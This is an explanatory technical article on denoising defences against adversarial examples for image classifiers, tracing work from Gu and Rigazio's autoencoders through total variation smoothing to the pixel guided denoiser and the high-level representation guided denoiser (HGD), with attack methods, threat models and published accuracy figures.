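# High-level representation guided denoisers (HGD) and total denoising (TD) as defences against adversarial examples

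## Adversarial examples and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. A denoising defence puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the classifier to try to undo the alteration. Some denoisers aim for total denoising (TD), a descriptive term for removing the whole alteration from the pixels. In December 2017, Liao, Liang and colleagues instead proposed a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. HGD learns to restore the classifier's internal response to the image, even if the pixels stay noisy.

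### Small changes and wrong labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a different label they had chosen. In one set of photographs the changes were almost invisible, yet AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise does much less damage. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after the team added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were computed for.

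The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the clean one. Researchers measure its size in several ways, and the work on HGD uses the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a limit of ε, an attacker may raise or lower every pixel value by at most that amount. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 4 allows changes of up to about 1.6% of the range, and ε = 16 allows up to about 6%.

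Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to show why such small shifts matter. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n even though ε stays fixed, and a colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 input values. Goodfellow et al. argued that deep networks, though nonlinear as a whole, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

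A deep classifier is a stack of layers. The lower and middle layers turn pixels into features, which are arrays of numbers whose values depend on patterns in the image. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The class with the highest score becomes the label. An untargeted attack tries to make the classifier output any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to make it output a particular one.

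### Computing the perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss J, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker can run the same machinery in reverse: keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

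Here x is the clean image, y its label and x* the adversarial example. The gradient ∇J shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

FGSM needs only one gradient computation, but it relies on a linear approximation of the loss over the whole distance ε. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of about 63–69% for ε between 2 and 32 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A much larger ε therefore seems to strengthen a one-step attack only slightly.

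Iterated FGSM takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a version that changes each pixel value by 1 per step, then clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16.

The form of projected gradient descent that became a standard test repeats FGSM in the same way but starts from a random point within the budget. The "projection" is the clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this attack 100,000 times around single images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments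 used small images and do not rule out rarer, worse perturbations.

### What the attacker knows

A defence has two basic scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it means little unless the attack and ε are also reported. An attack searches for adversarial examples, and failing to find one does not prove that none exist. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) therefore warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that attacks a defender prepares in advance are not a sufficient test.

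It also matters what the attacker knows. Write f for the classifier and D for the denoiser, so that the protected system computes f(D(x)).

An oblivious attacker has full access to the classifier f but does not know that the denoiser D exists. The attacker therefore computes a perturbation against f alone, and the test is whether D removes it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and regard the test as the minimum that any defence should pass.

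A transfer attacker lacks the weights of f and computes the perturbation on another model. This often works. Szegedy and colleagues found that one altered image could mislead networks with different designs, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. Transfer attacks are weaker than direct attacks, though. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with one-step perturbations at ε = 16. Its error rate was 69.6% when they computed the perturbations on Inception v3 itself and 43.8% when they computed them on the related Inception v4. Iterated attacks do more harm than one-step attacks to the model they were computed on, but they transfer less reliably.

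An adaptive white-box attacker knows both the classifier f and the denoiser D. Since the denoiser is also a neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through both networks and search for a perturbation that still works after denoising.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" vary in meaning between papers. Liao and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the attacker computed it on the classifier, and they acknowledge in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call such attacks oblivious. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box" for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, so the same experiment could be "white-box" in one paper and "black-box" in the other. The "black-box" tests of HGD used perturbations computed on Inception v4 without a denoiser. This is a weaker test than Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge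 attack, in which the attacker knows what kind of defence is in place and trains a substitute copy of it to develop the attack.

A defence can do well against oblivious attacks and still fail against an attack aimed at it. Carlini and Wagner examined one such defence, a detector rather than a denoiser, made by retraining a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. It flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples from oblivious attacks. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the retrained network itself, the attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the unprotected network.

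A denoiser is trained on perturbations that mislead the classifier alone, which are the kind an oblivious attacker produces. An adaptive attacker can search for other perturbations, including ones that the denoiser leaves in place or makes worse. High accuracy against oblivious attacks therefore shows that the denoiser can remove perturbations like those it was trained on. It does not measure how well the denoiser works against an attacker who takes it into account, as researchers did with HGD in 2018.

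### Adversarial training

The main alternative to cleaning the input is to change the classifier. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the losses on clean and FGSM images. Their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on clean digits also fell slightly.

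Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer problem is to choose weights θ that minimise the average of those worst losses. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry's team approximated it with projected gradient descent. Although this defence is built for the strongest attacker, its accuracy still depended on the attack. Their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 95% against transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46% and 64% respectively.

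Running many attack steps for every training image takes a lot of computation, so developers working on ImageNet used one step. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained this way can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by distorting its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient points in a poor direction. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the one-step attack fail even though harmful perturbations remain close by. To expose it, they added a small random step before the gradient step, which moved the attack out of the distorted region. This raised the error rate of an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8% with the same overall budget of ε = 16.

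Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training attacks from other, fixed models, so the network cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16, calculated by subtracting their error rates from 100%. The direct attack takes one step towards the class that the model rates least likely. The transfer column gives the lowest accuracy over several attacks computed on models not used in training.

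| Classifier and training | Clean | Direct one-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial (two outside models) | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
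| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Attacks transferred from other models reduced the adversarially trained Inception v3's accuracy more than the direct attack did. A white-box attacker could have used them too, so the 73.4% figure overstated the network's robustness. Ensemble training closed most of the gap between transferred and direct attacks but lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. It did not make the networks safe from stronger direct attacks. Tramèr's team reported that under iterated attacks and the attack with a random first step, their error rates were similar to those of the ordinary adversarially trained network.

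Liao and colleagues compared HGD with ensemble adversarial training, which they called the state of the art for large images. It was strong mainly against transfer attacks. A denoiser that beat it on transferred or oblivious attacks would have shown real progress against those attacks, but adaptive white-box attacks would have remained an unsolved problem for both defences.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the most reliable defence, but reports a side effect. Perturbations computed on the 36 adversarially trained models it studied transfer to other models better than perturbations computed on ordinary networks. Tramèr's team found the reverse in 2017, but their source networks had learned to mask their gradients, which would weaken any one-step attack computed on them.

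### The appeal of a denoiser

Adversarial training requires training the classifier again. For Inception v3, the ensemble version took 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for the earlier one-step version, and Tramèr and colleagues spread the work over 50 machines. With a denoiser, the developer freezes the classifier's weights, trains only the new network and places it in front of the classifier. The developer can later remove the denoiser without changing the classifier, and one denoiser might serve several classifiers. However, the denoiser adds some computation for every image and can reduce accuracy on clean images by altering them.

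The idea also fits how perturbations look, since magnified ones resemble fine-grained noise, which engineers have long had tools to remove. Kurakin and colleagues caution that blurring adversarial perturbations often reveals substantial coarse patterns as well, which the eye tends to miss. A filter that removes only fine grain may leave those patterns behind. They also note that defences of this kind can be effective when the attacker is unaware of them but have failed in white-box tests.

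Early successes on MNIST should be interpreted with particular care. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme removes most small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues observed that rounding alone makes a model about as robust on MNIST as adversarial training does. Rounding does not work for photographs, because it removes the intermediate shades that make up the picture.

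## Total denoising and the attempt to restore every pixel (2014–2017)

No published defence against adversarial examples appears to be called "total denoising". The term describes only the aim of restoring the original image for the classifier.

The attacker adds a perturbation dx* = x* − x to the clean image x, producing the adversarial image x*. The denoiser turns x* into x̂, and so subtracts dx̂ = x* − x̂. Liao and colleagues describe dx̂ = dx* as the ideal result, since the denoiser would then have subtracted exactly what the attacker added. They also write that a pixel-restoring denoiser suppresses "the total noise", which is close to the term "total denoising".

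### Two similar names

Total variation denoising is an image-smoothing method from 1992. "Total" refers to the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels across the whole image, not to how much noise the method removes. Researchers used total variation denoising against adversarial examples in 2017.

The other method with a similar name, *Total Denoising* (Hermosilla, Ritschel and Ropinski, 2019), has a different purpose. It cleans 3D point clouds, the sets of points that a scanner records on the surfaces of objects. Noise in a scan can affect all of a point's coordinates, whereas noise in a photograph changes only the values of pixels, not their positions. Hermosilla's team called such scan noise "total" by analogy with total least squares, a technique for fitting a line to data with errors in both coordinates.

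Their network is trained only on noisy scans. It predicts each point from its neighbours, and an extra training term steers the prediction towards the nearest of the many surface positions that could have produced the point. Given enough scans, it did about as well as networks trained on clean examples. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Point Cloud Denoising* (2025) describes it as the first point-cloud denoiser to need no labelled training data. The method was designed for accidental scanner noise, not for adversarial attacks.

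*APC* (2026), a defence for point-cloud classifiers, distinguishes denoising, which tries to recover accurate geometry, from adversarial defence, which has to preserve whatever the classifier needs for its task. Designers of the early image denoisers treated these goals as one, expecting that restoring the pixels would also restore the correct label.

### Autoencoders on handwritten digits

An autoencoder is a network made of an encoder, which compresses the input into a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from them. A denoising autoencoder learns to output the clean version of a corrupted input. The smaller set of numbers cannot hold every detail, so the network does best by keeping the structure that its training images share.

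According to Liao and colleagues, the first to propose this as a defence were Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They worked with MNIST digits and four small classifiers. To attack a classifier, they searched for a perturbation r that minimised

$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x+r,\, l)$$

where L is the classifier's loss for a chosen label l, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours small perturbations. They picked c so that at least 99% of the altered digits would fool the classifier.

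Gu and Rigazio first tried ordinary blurring. With a blur kernel of size 11, their convolutional classifier's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 100% to 43.8%, but its error on clean digits rose from 0.9% to 4.0%. Blurring removed part of the perturbation, but not enough to bring accuracy close to that on clean digits.

They then trained an autoencoder whose layers had 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units, with one input and one output for each pixel. It learned to map adversarial digits back to the originals and clean digits to themselves. On perturbations computed on the same classifier as its training examples, the error rate fell from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%. On perturbations computed on a different classifier, the error rate was at most 9.2%.

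Gu and Rigazio trained another autoencoder without adversarial examples, using digits with random Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was a tenth of the brightness range. It did nearly as well, reducing the error rates on adversarial digits to between 4.9% and 11.5%. On MNIST, a denoiser could therefore achieve most of the improvement by learning what digits look like. This may be largely because MNIST images are unusually easy to clean.

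The defence failed once the attacker took it into account. Gu and Rigazio joined the autoencoder to the classifier and ran the same attack on the combined network. Although this system had neutralised almost all the old adversarial examples, fooling it with new ones took smaller perturbations than fooling the classifier alone. The average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the smallest classifier and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional one.

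Gu and Rigazio suggested that this was because the autoencoder had been trained without any information about the classification task, so it might have extra blind spots with respect to that task. They concluded that the whole system should be trained together, and proposed a classifier called the Deep Contractive Network. Its training penalises each layer if small changes in the layer's input cause large changes in its output. For the smallest classifier, this raised the average distortion that an attack needed from 0.084 to 0.107, but the attacks still succeeded every time.

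### Smoothing photographs

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) moved from digits to ImageNet photographs in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They tested five ways of transforming an image before classification, including total variation minimisation, which they also call total variance minimisation.

A plain wall has low total variation and a gravel path has high total variation. A fine-grained perturbation raises the total, because it makes neighbouring pixels differ more. The 1992 method, by Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi, looks for an image that stays close to the noisy one but has less total variation. Guo's team added a random step. They discarded each pixel value with a probability of one half, then rebuilt the picture from the remaining values by solving

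$$\min_{z}\; \|M \odot (z - x^{*})\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here z is the rebuilt image. The mask M is 1 where the method keeps a pixel value and 0 where it discards one, so the first term measures closeness only at the values it kept. For each colour channel, TV(z) adds up the Euclidean distances between adjacent rows of pixels and between adjacent columns. The constant λ, which Guo and colleagues set at 0.03, weights smoothness relative to closeness.

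The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum. However, it must solve the problem from scratch for every image, which slows classification, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists this as a drawback.

In Guo's example pictures, the perturbation almost vanishes from plain backgrounds. The method also changes textured areas, where real detail varies as quickly as the perturbation. Guo and colleagues expected these changes to do little harm because no attacker had designed them.

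*Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that the whole image should be smoothed, although it applies total variation denoising against a different attack, which inflates the amount of data that one part of a split network must send to another. The paper observes that plain smoothing reduces performance on the task because fine detail also contains useful information, so it smooths only the background. At ε = 16, this cut the data size by 28% and improved accuracy by 7.7%.

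Guo's team also tried a more drastic method, image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from a database of a million small patches of clean photographs. No pixel in the result comes from the adversarial image, but the perturbation can still influence which patches are used, because the method matches each one to the corresponding part of that image.

### How well smoothing worked

Guo and colleagues first ran oblivious attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They used FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last two are designed to find perturbations with a small Euclidean length. DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to balance the perturbation's size against its effect on the logits.

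The attacks nearly always succeeded against the undefended classifier, which labelled about 76% of clean images correctly. With total variation minimisation or quilting, it labelled 30–40% of the adversarial images correctly. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops instead gave 40–60%, although cropping does not try to restore the pixels.

Guo and colleagues attributed this partly to ResNet-50's training, which had included cropped images but no smoothed or quilted ones. Even a successfully cleaned image could therefore differ from those the network had trained on. They then trained new ResNet-50 networks on transformed images, which greatly increased accuracy on the existing adversarial images.

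They then computed new oblivious attacks on the retrained networks. The table compares the results for total variation minimisation with those of a network trained with ensemble adversarial training. The perturbations' Euclidean length averaged 6% of the image's.

| Attack | Total variation minimisation with retrained classifier | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 80.3% |
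| FGSM | 31.4% | 69.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 41.0% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.7% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.4% | 22.2% |

Smoothing did much better than the adversarially trained network against every attack except FGSM, which was used in that network's training. But the comparison favours smoothing, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Their attacker did not know about the smoothing step, whereas nothing in the adversarially trained network was hidden from the attacker. The two networks also had different designs.

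However, the developer had to retrain the classifier, which a denoiser is meant to avoid, and the retrained classifier lost about ten points of accuracy on clean images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) calls this kind of loss the biggest obstacle for most defences that transform the input.

Guo and colleagues believed their method would also hinder an attacker who knew about it. The random choice of pixels changes the output each time, and the optimisation is hard to differentiate, so the attacker cannot easily compute a gradient through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon described how to get around both obstacles by approximating the gradient of the smoothing step and averaging over many random draws.

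### The pixel guided denoiser

Liao's team trained a network to do the cleaning instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each image. Their pixel guided denoiser learns from pairs of clean and adversarial photographs by minimising

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_1$$

This pixel loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the clean image and the denoised one. Computing it requires neither class labels nor the classifier. An error of a given size adds the same amount to the loss wherever it falls in the image, whether or not it affects the predicted label. To make the adversarial image in each pair, Liao and colleagues ran FGSM and iterated FGSM against three ImageNet classifiers, with ε from 1 to 16.

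They tested two designs with this loss. The first was a denoising autoencoder like Gu and Rigazio's, but with convolutional layers to suit larger images. Its drawback was the bottleneck between the encoder and the decoder. A compressed code may be enough for a handwritten digit, but the decoder cannot reconstruct the fur, leaves and lettering in a photograph if the encoder has discarded them.

The second design, the denoising U-net or DUNET, adds a route around the bottleneck. Its basic unit is a convolution, which computes each output value from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, followed by a step that rescales the values and another that replaces negative values with zero. The encoder has five blocks of these units. The first works at full resolution, and each of the other four halves the width and height, so the last set of features is a sixteenth as wide as the image.

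Four decoder blocks then restore the resolution. Each enlarges the features it receives from the previous block, joins them to the encoder features of the same size, and processes the two together. These joins, called lateral connections, pass fine detail straight from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the compression.

DUNET also has a different output. The autoencoder has to produce the whole picture, whereas DUNET estimates only the perturbation dx̂ and subtracts it from the input:

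$$\hat{x} = x^{*} - d\hat{x}$$

If the network outputs zero, the photograph passes through to the classifier unchanged. The network therefore does not have to reconstruct most of the picture, and training can focus on the small difference between the adversarial image and the clean one.

### Cleaner pixels, wrong labels

Liao and colleagues placed each design in front of Inception v3 and tested it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For the oblivious attacks, they ran FGSM on Inception v3 and four-step iterated FGSM on a group of three classifiers that included it. For the transfer attacks, they ran the same two methods on Inception v4. The first table shows the pixel error, which is the L1 distance from the clean image, where lower is better. The second shows accuracy. Each figure for an attack averages the two methods.

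| Pixel error | No defence | Autoencoder | DUNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0150 |
| Oblivious attacks, ε = 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 |
| Oblivious attacks, ε = 16 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |
| Transfer attacks, ε = 4 | 0.0176 | 0.0360 | 0.0140 |
| Transfer attacks, ε = 16 | 0.0451 | 0.0369 | 0.0181 |

| Accuracy | No defence | Autoencoder | DUNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
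| Oblivious attacks, ε = 4 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Oblivious attacks, ε = 16 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |
| Transfer attacks, ε = 4 | 61.2% | 55.9% | 67.5% |
| Transfer attacks, ε = 16 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 55.7% |

DUNET restored the pixels far better than the autoencoder in every row of the table. On clean images, it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 points, while the autoencoder lowered it by more than 18. DUNET also raised accuracy under transfer attacks by about 6 points at ε = 4 and 15 points at ε = 16.

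Against oblivious attacks, the ranking reversed. At ε = 4, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%, even though its images were about twice as far from the originals as the adversarial images were. DUNET brought the images closer to the originals, but accuracy reached only 20.0%. At ε = 16, DUNET removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence.

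The supplement by Liao and colleagues shows that the iterated attack was harder for DUNET than FGSM was. At ε = 4, DUNET raised accuracy from 21.6% to 31.0% on FGSM images, but only from 7.4% to 8.9% on the iterated attack. The autoencoder reached about 51% on both. The small drop at ε = 16 came entirely from FGSM, where accuracy fell from 23.9% to 21.8%. Accuracy on the iterated attack rose by about one point, to 5.9%.

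The pixel loss adds lost detail and leftover perturbation together, although they affect the classifier very differently. The autoencoder's error stayed close to 0.036 whether the input was clean or adversarial, which suggests that most of it was lost detail. Losing detail reduces accuracy on every image, but it can also destroy the perturbation. With the autoencoder, accuracy fell by only 7 points between clean images and oblivious attacks at ε = 4, compared with 55 points for DUNET.

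Liao and colleagues also compared the perturbations DUNET predicted with the real ones and found that it typically subtracted only a fraction of the correct amount. As a crude correction, they doubled the predicted perturbation before subtracting it. Accuracy against oblivious attacks rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at ε = 4 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at ε = 16. Clean accuracy fell to 73.7%, because the correction also doubled any mistaken changes to unaltered images.

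Incomplete removal therefore explains some of the failure, but doubling still left the classifier well short of its accuracy on clean images. The amount of leftover error also does not predict whether the classifier will label an image correctly. At ε = 4, DUNET's images had an average pixel error of 0.0140 after both oblivious and transfer attacks, but Inception v3 classified 20.0% of them correctly after oblivious attacks and 67.5% after transfer attacks. The small remainder of an attack computed on Inception v3 still misled it, and Liao and colleagues traced this to the way the remainder grows as it passes through the classifier's layers.

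## How HGD trains a denoiser with the classifier's features (December 2017)

Liao and colleagues call this growth of a leftover perturbation "error amplification". HGD keeps the pixel guided denoiser's network, DUNET, and changes only the loss. The new loss measures the remaining difference between the denoised and clean images near the top of the classifier, after that difference has grown.

### Measuring error amplification

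To follow a perturbation through Inception v3, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's features for a clean image x with its features for a perturbed version x_p:

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here f_l(x) is the array of numbers that layer l outputs for the image x, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. Dividing by the size of the clean features puts all layers on the same scale. For example, an E_l of 0.1 means the perturbation changed the features by a tenth of their total size.

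They averaged E_l over 30 randomly chosen images attacked with four-step iterated FGSM at ε = 16. For comparison, they also measured it for images with Gaussian noise and for the adversarial images after the pixel guided denoiser had processed them. The denoiser greatly reduced the perturbation in the pixels, but what remained grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was close to the level for untreated adversarial images and far above that for Gaussian noise. The test covered only a few images and one attack, but the result fits the accuracy figures, which show that the denoiser gave almost no protection against this attack.

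Other researchers have measured similar effects. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), published four months before HGD, examined the ImageNet network that the iCub humanoid robot uses to recognise objects. Slight adversarial changes to an image moved the network's deep features a long way, while random changes barely moved them. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports error amplification in networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, measured by the squared difference between normalised feature values instead of E_l.

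Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a ratio very similar to E_l in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They calculated it separately for each channel (one of the feature maps that make up a layer's output) and attacked a VGG-16 classifier for CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent. The table gives their ratios for the last four convolutional layers of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

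| Convolutional layer | Ordinary, ε = 1 | Ordinary, ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

In the ordinary network, changing each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255 was enough to change the features of layer 13 by more than their own size. Adversarial training reduced the ratio of this change to the clean features by a factor of about ten. The exact ratios are somewhat unreliable, because dividing by a channel's clean output gives very large values when that output is near zero. Some ratios exceeded 20 directly after the steps that replace negative values with zero.

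With Gaussian noise, by contrast, the ratio in the ordinary network peaked at the third layer, dropped sharply and then rose again through the later layers. The later layers can therefore amplify random noise too, but the early layers first suppress much of it.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found the growth to be more uneven across layers than Liao and colleagues' description of it as progressive suggests. They measured how much the average squared change in the features grew from one layer to the next in 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. They used harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise to set an upper bound on normal growth at each step. Of the attacked images, 87.5% exceeded the bound at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones.

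On average, the largest step made up about 70% of the sum of all the growth ratios. This somewhat overstates how concentrated the growth is, because the ratios multiply rather than add. If four ratios are 10, 2, 2 and 2, the first makes up more than 60% of the sum, but the other three together multiply the perturbation by eight. Yun and colleagues describe the pattern as dependent on the setting, not as a universal property of networks.

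### An example with one linear score

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples also shows why a small remainder can do so much damage. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each one by 0.03, slightly less than ε = 8 on the usual scale.

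The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 to the score, so 10,000 of them raise it by 3. The table compares this attack with three other changes to the image.

| Change to the image | Error per pixel | Total pixel error | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.03 | 300 | 3 |
| Attack with 90% removed from every pixel | 0.003 | 30 | 0.3 |
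| Random noise of +0.03 or −0.03 | 0.03 | 300 | typically 0.03 |
| Attack reversed on half the pixels | 0.03 | 300 | 0 |

With random noise, the 10,000 contributions have random signs, so they mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its size is typically 0.0003 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.03. The remainder in the second row has only a tenth of the noise's pixel error but shifts the score ten times as far. If the correct class leads its nearest rival by 0.2, the remainder can change the label, but the noise almost never will.

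For the same amount of pixel error, the attack is therefore 100 times as effective as random noise, where 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose class boundaries are nearly flat.

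Fawzi and colleagues also considered perturbations that are only partly adversarial. If the attacker can search only a randomly chosen 1% of the image's dimensions, the perturbation has to be about 10 times as long as the smallest one that fools the classifier, whereas a fully random perturbation has to be about √d times as long. What is left of a perturbation after denoising can therefore still fool the classifier, even if the denoiser has randomised most of its direction.

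The denoiser in the last row of the table subtracts 0.06, twice what the attacker added, from half the pixels and leaves the other half alone. Half of the pixels now push the score up by 1.5 in total and the other half push it down by 1.5, so the score returns exactly to its original value. The total pixel error is still 300, so the pixel loss is the same as for the untreated adversarial image and ten times that of the image in the second row, but a loss calculated from the score would be zero.

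A loss on the score does not penalise the many pixel errors that leave the score unchanged. With one score and 10,000 pixels, an image can change in 9,999 independent directions without affecting the score. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, and a colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. Even if a denoiser has to keep every logit fixed, very small changes in at least 269,000 independent directions have almost no effect on the logits.

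### The HGD loss and its variants

HGD replaces the pixel loss with the difference between the classifier's features for the denoised image x̂ and for the clean image x:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Liao and colleagues tried two layers as l. The feature guided denoiser (FGD) uses the topmost convolutional layer. Inception v3 averages this layer's outputs over the whole image and passes them to a linear layer that computes the logits, so the outputs are closely related to the final label. Image generation researchers call this type of loss perceptual loss or feature matching loss.

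The logits guided denoiser (LGD) compares logits, which represent the classification result directly but give the denoiser less detailed guidance than the convolutional features do. LGD became the team's default version.

A third variant, the class label guided denoiser (CGD), uses the classifier's ordinary classification loss J, calculated for the denoised image and its true label y.

| Denoiser | What the loss measures | Needs class labels | Needs the classifier during training |
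|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel guided denoiser | Difference in pixel values | No | No |
| FGD | Difference in the topmost convolutional features | No | Yes |
| LGD | Difference in the logits | No | Yes |
| CGD | Classification loss for the true label | Yes | Yes |

FGD and LGD need no labels because their target is the classifier's response to the clean photograph. They therefore also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. If Inception v3 mislabels a clean photograph, a perfect LGD would make it give the same wrong label to the adversarial version. CGD's loss uses the true label instead of the clean photograph, so the denoiser may make any change that raises the score of the correct class relative to the others.

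Training against true labels is risky because of label leaking, which Liao and colleagues mention in their account of FGSM. If an attacker computes the gradient with the true label, the perturbation can contain information about that label. A denoiser could learn to use this information and appear better than it is. Liao and colleagues recommend computing FGSM with the classifier's predicted class instead.

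### Where the gradients flow

The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout, and training changes only the denoiser's weights w. The adversarial image x* passes through the denoiser to produce x̂, which then passes through the classifier as far as layer l. The clean image passes through the same classifier without the denoiser to provide the target. The training program works backwards from the loss, through the classifier to the pixels of x̂, and from those pixels to the denoiser:

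$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial w}\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial \hat{x}}\right)^{\top}\mathrm{sign}\big(f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\big)$$

The sign term on the right gives whether each feature is too high or too low. The middle term gives how strongly each pixel of the denoised image affects each feature, and the left term gives how each weight in the denoiser affects each pixel.

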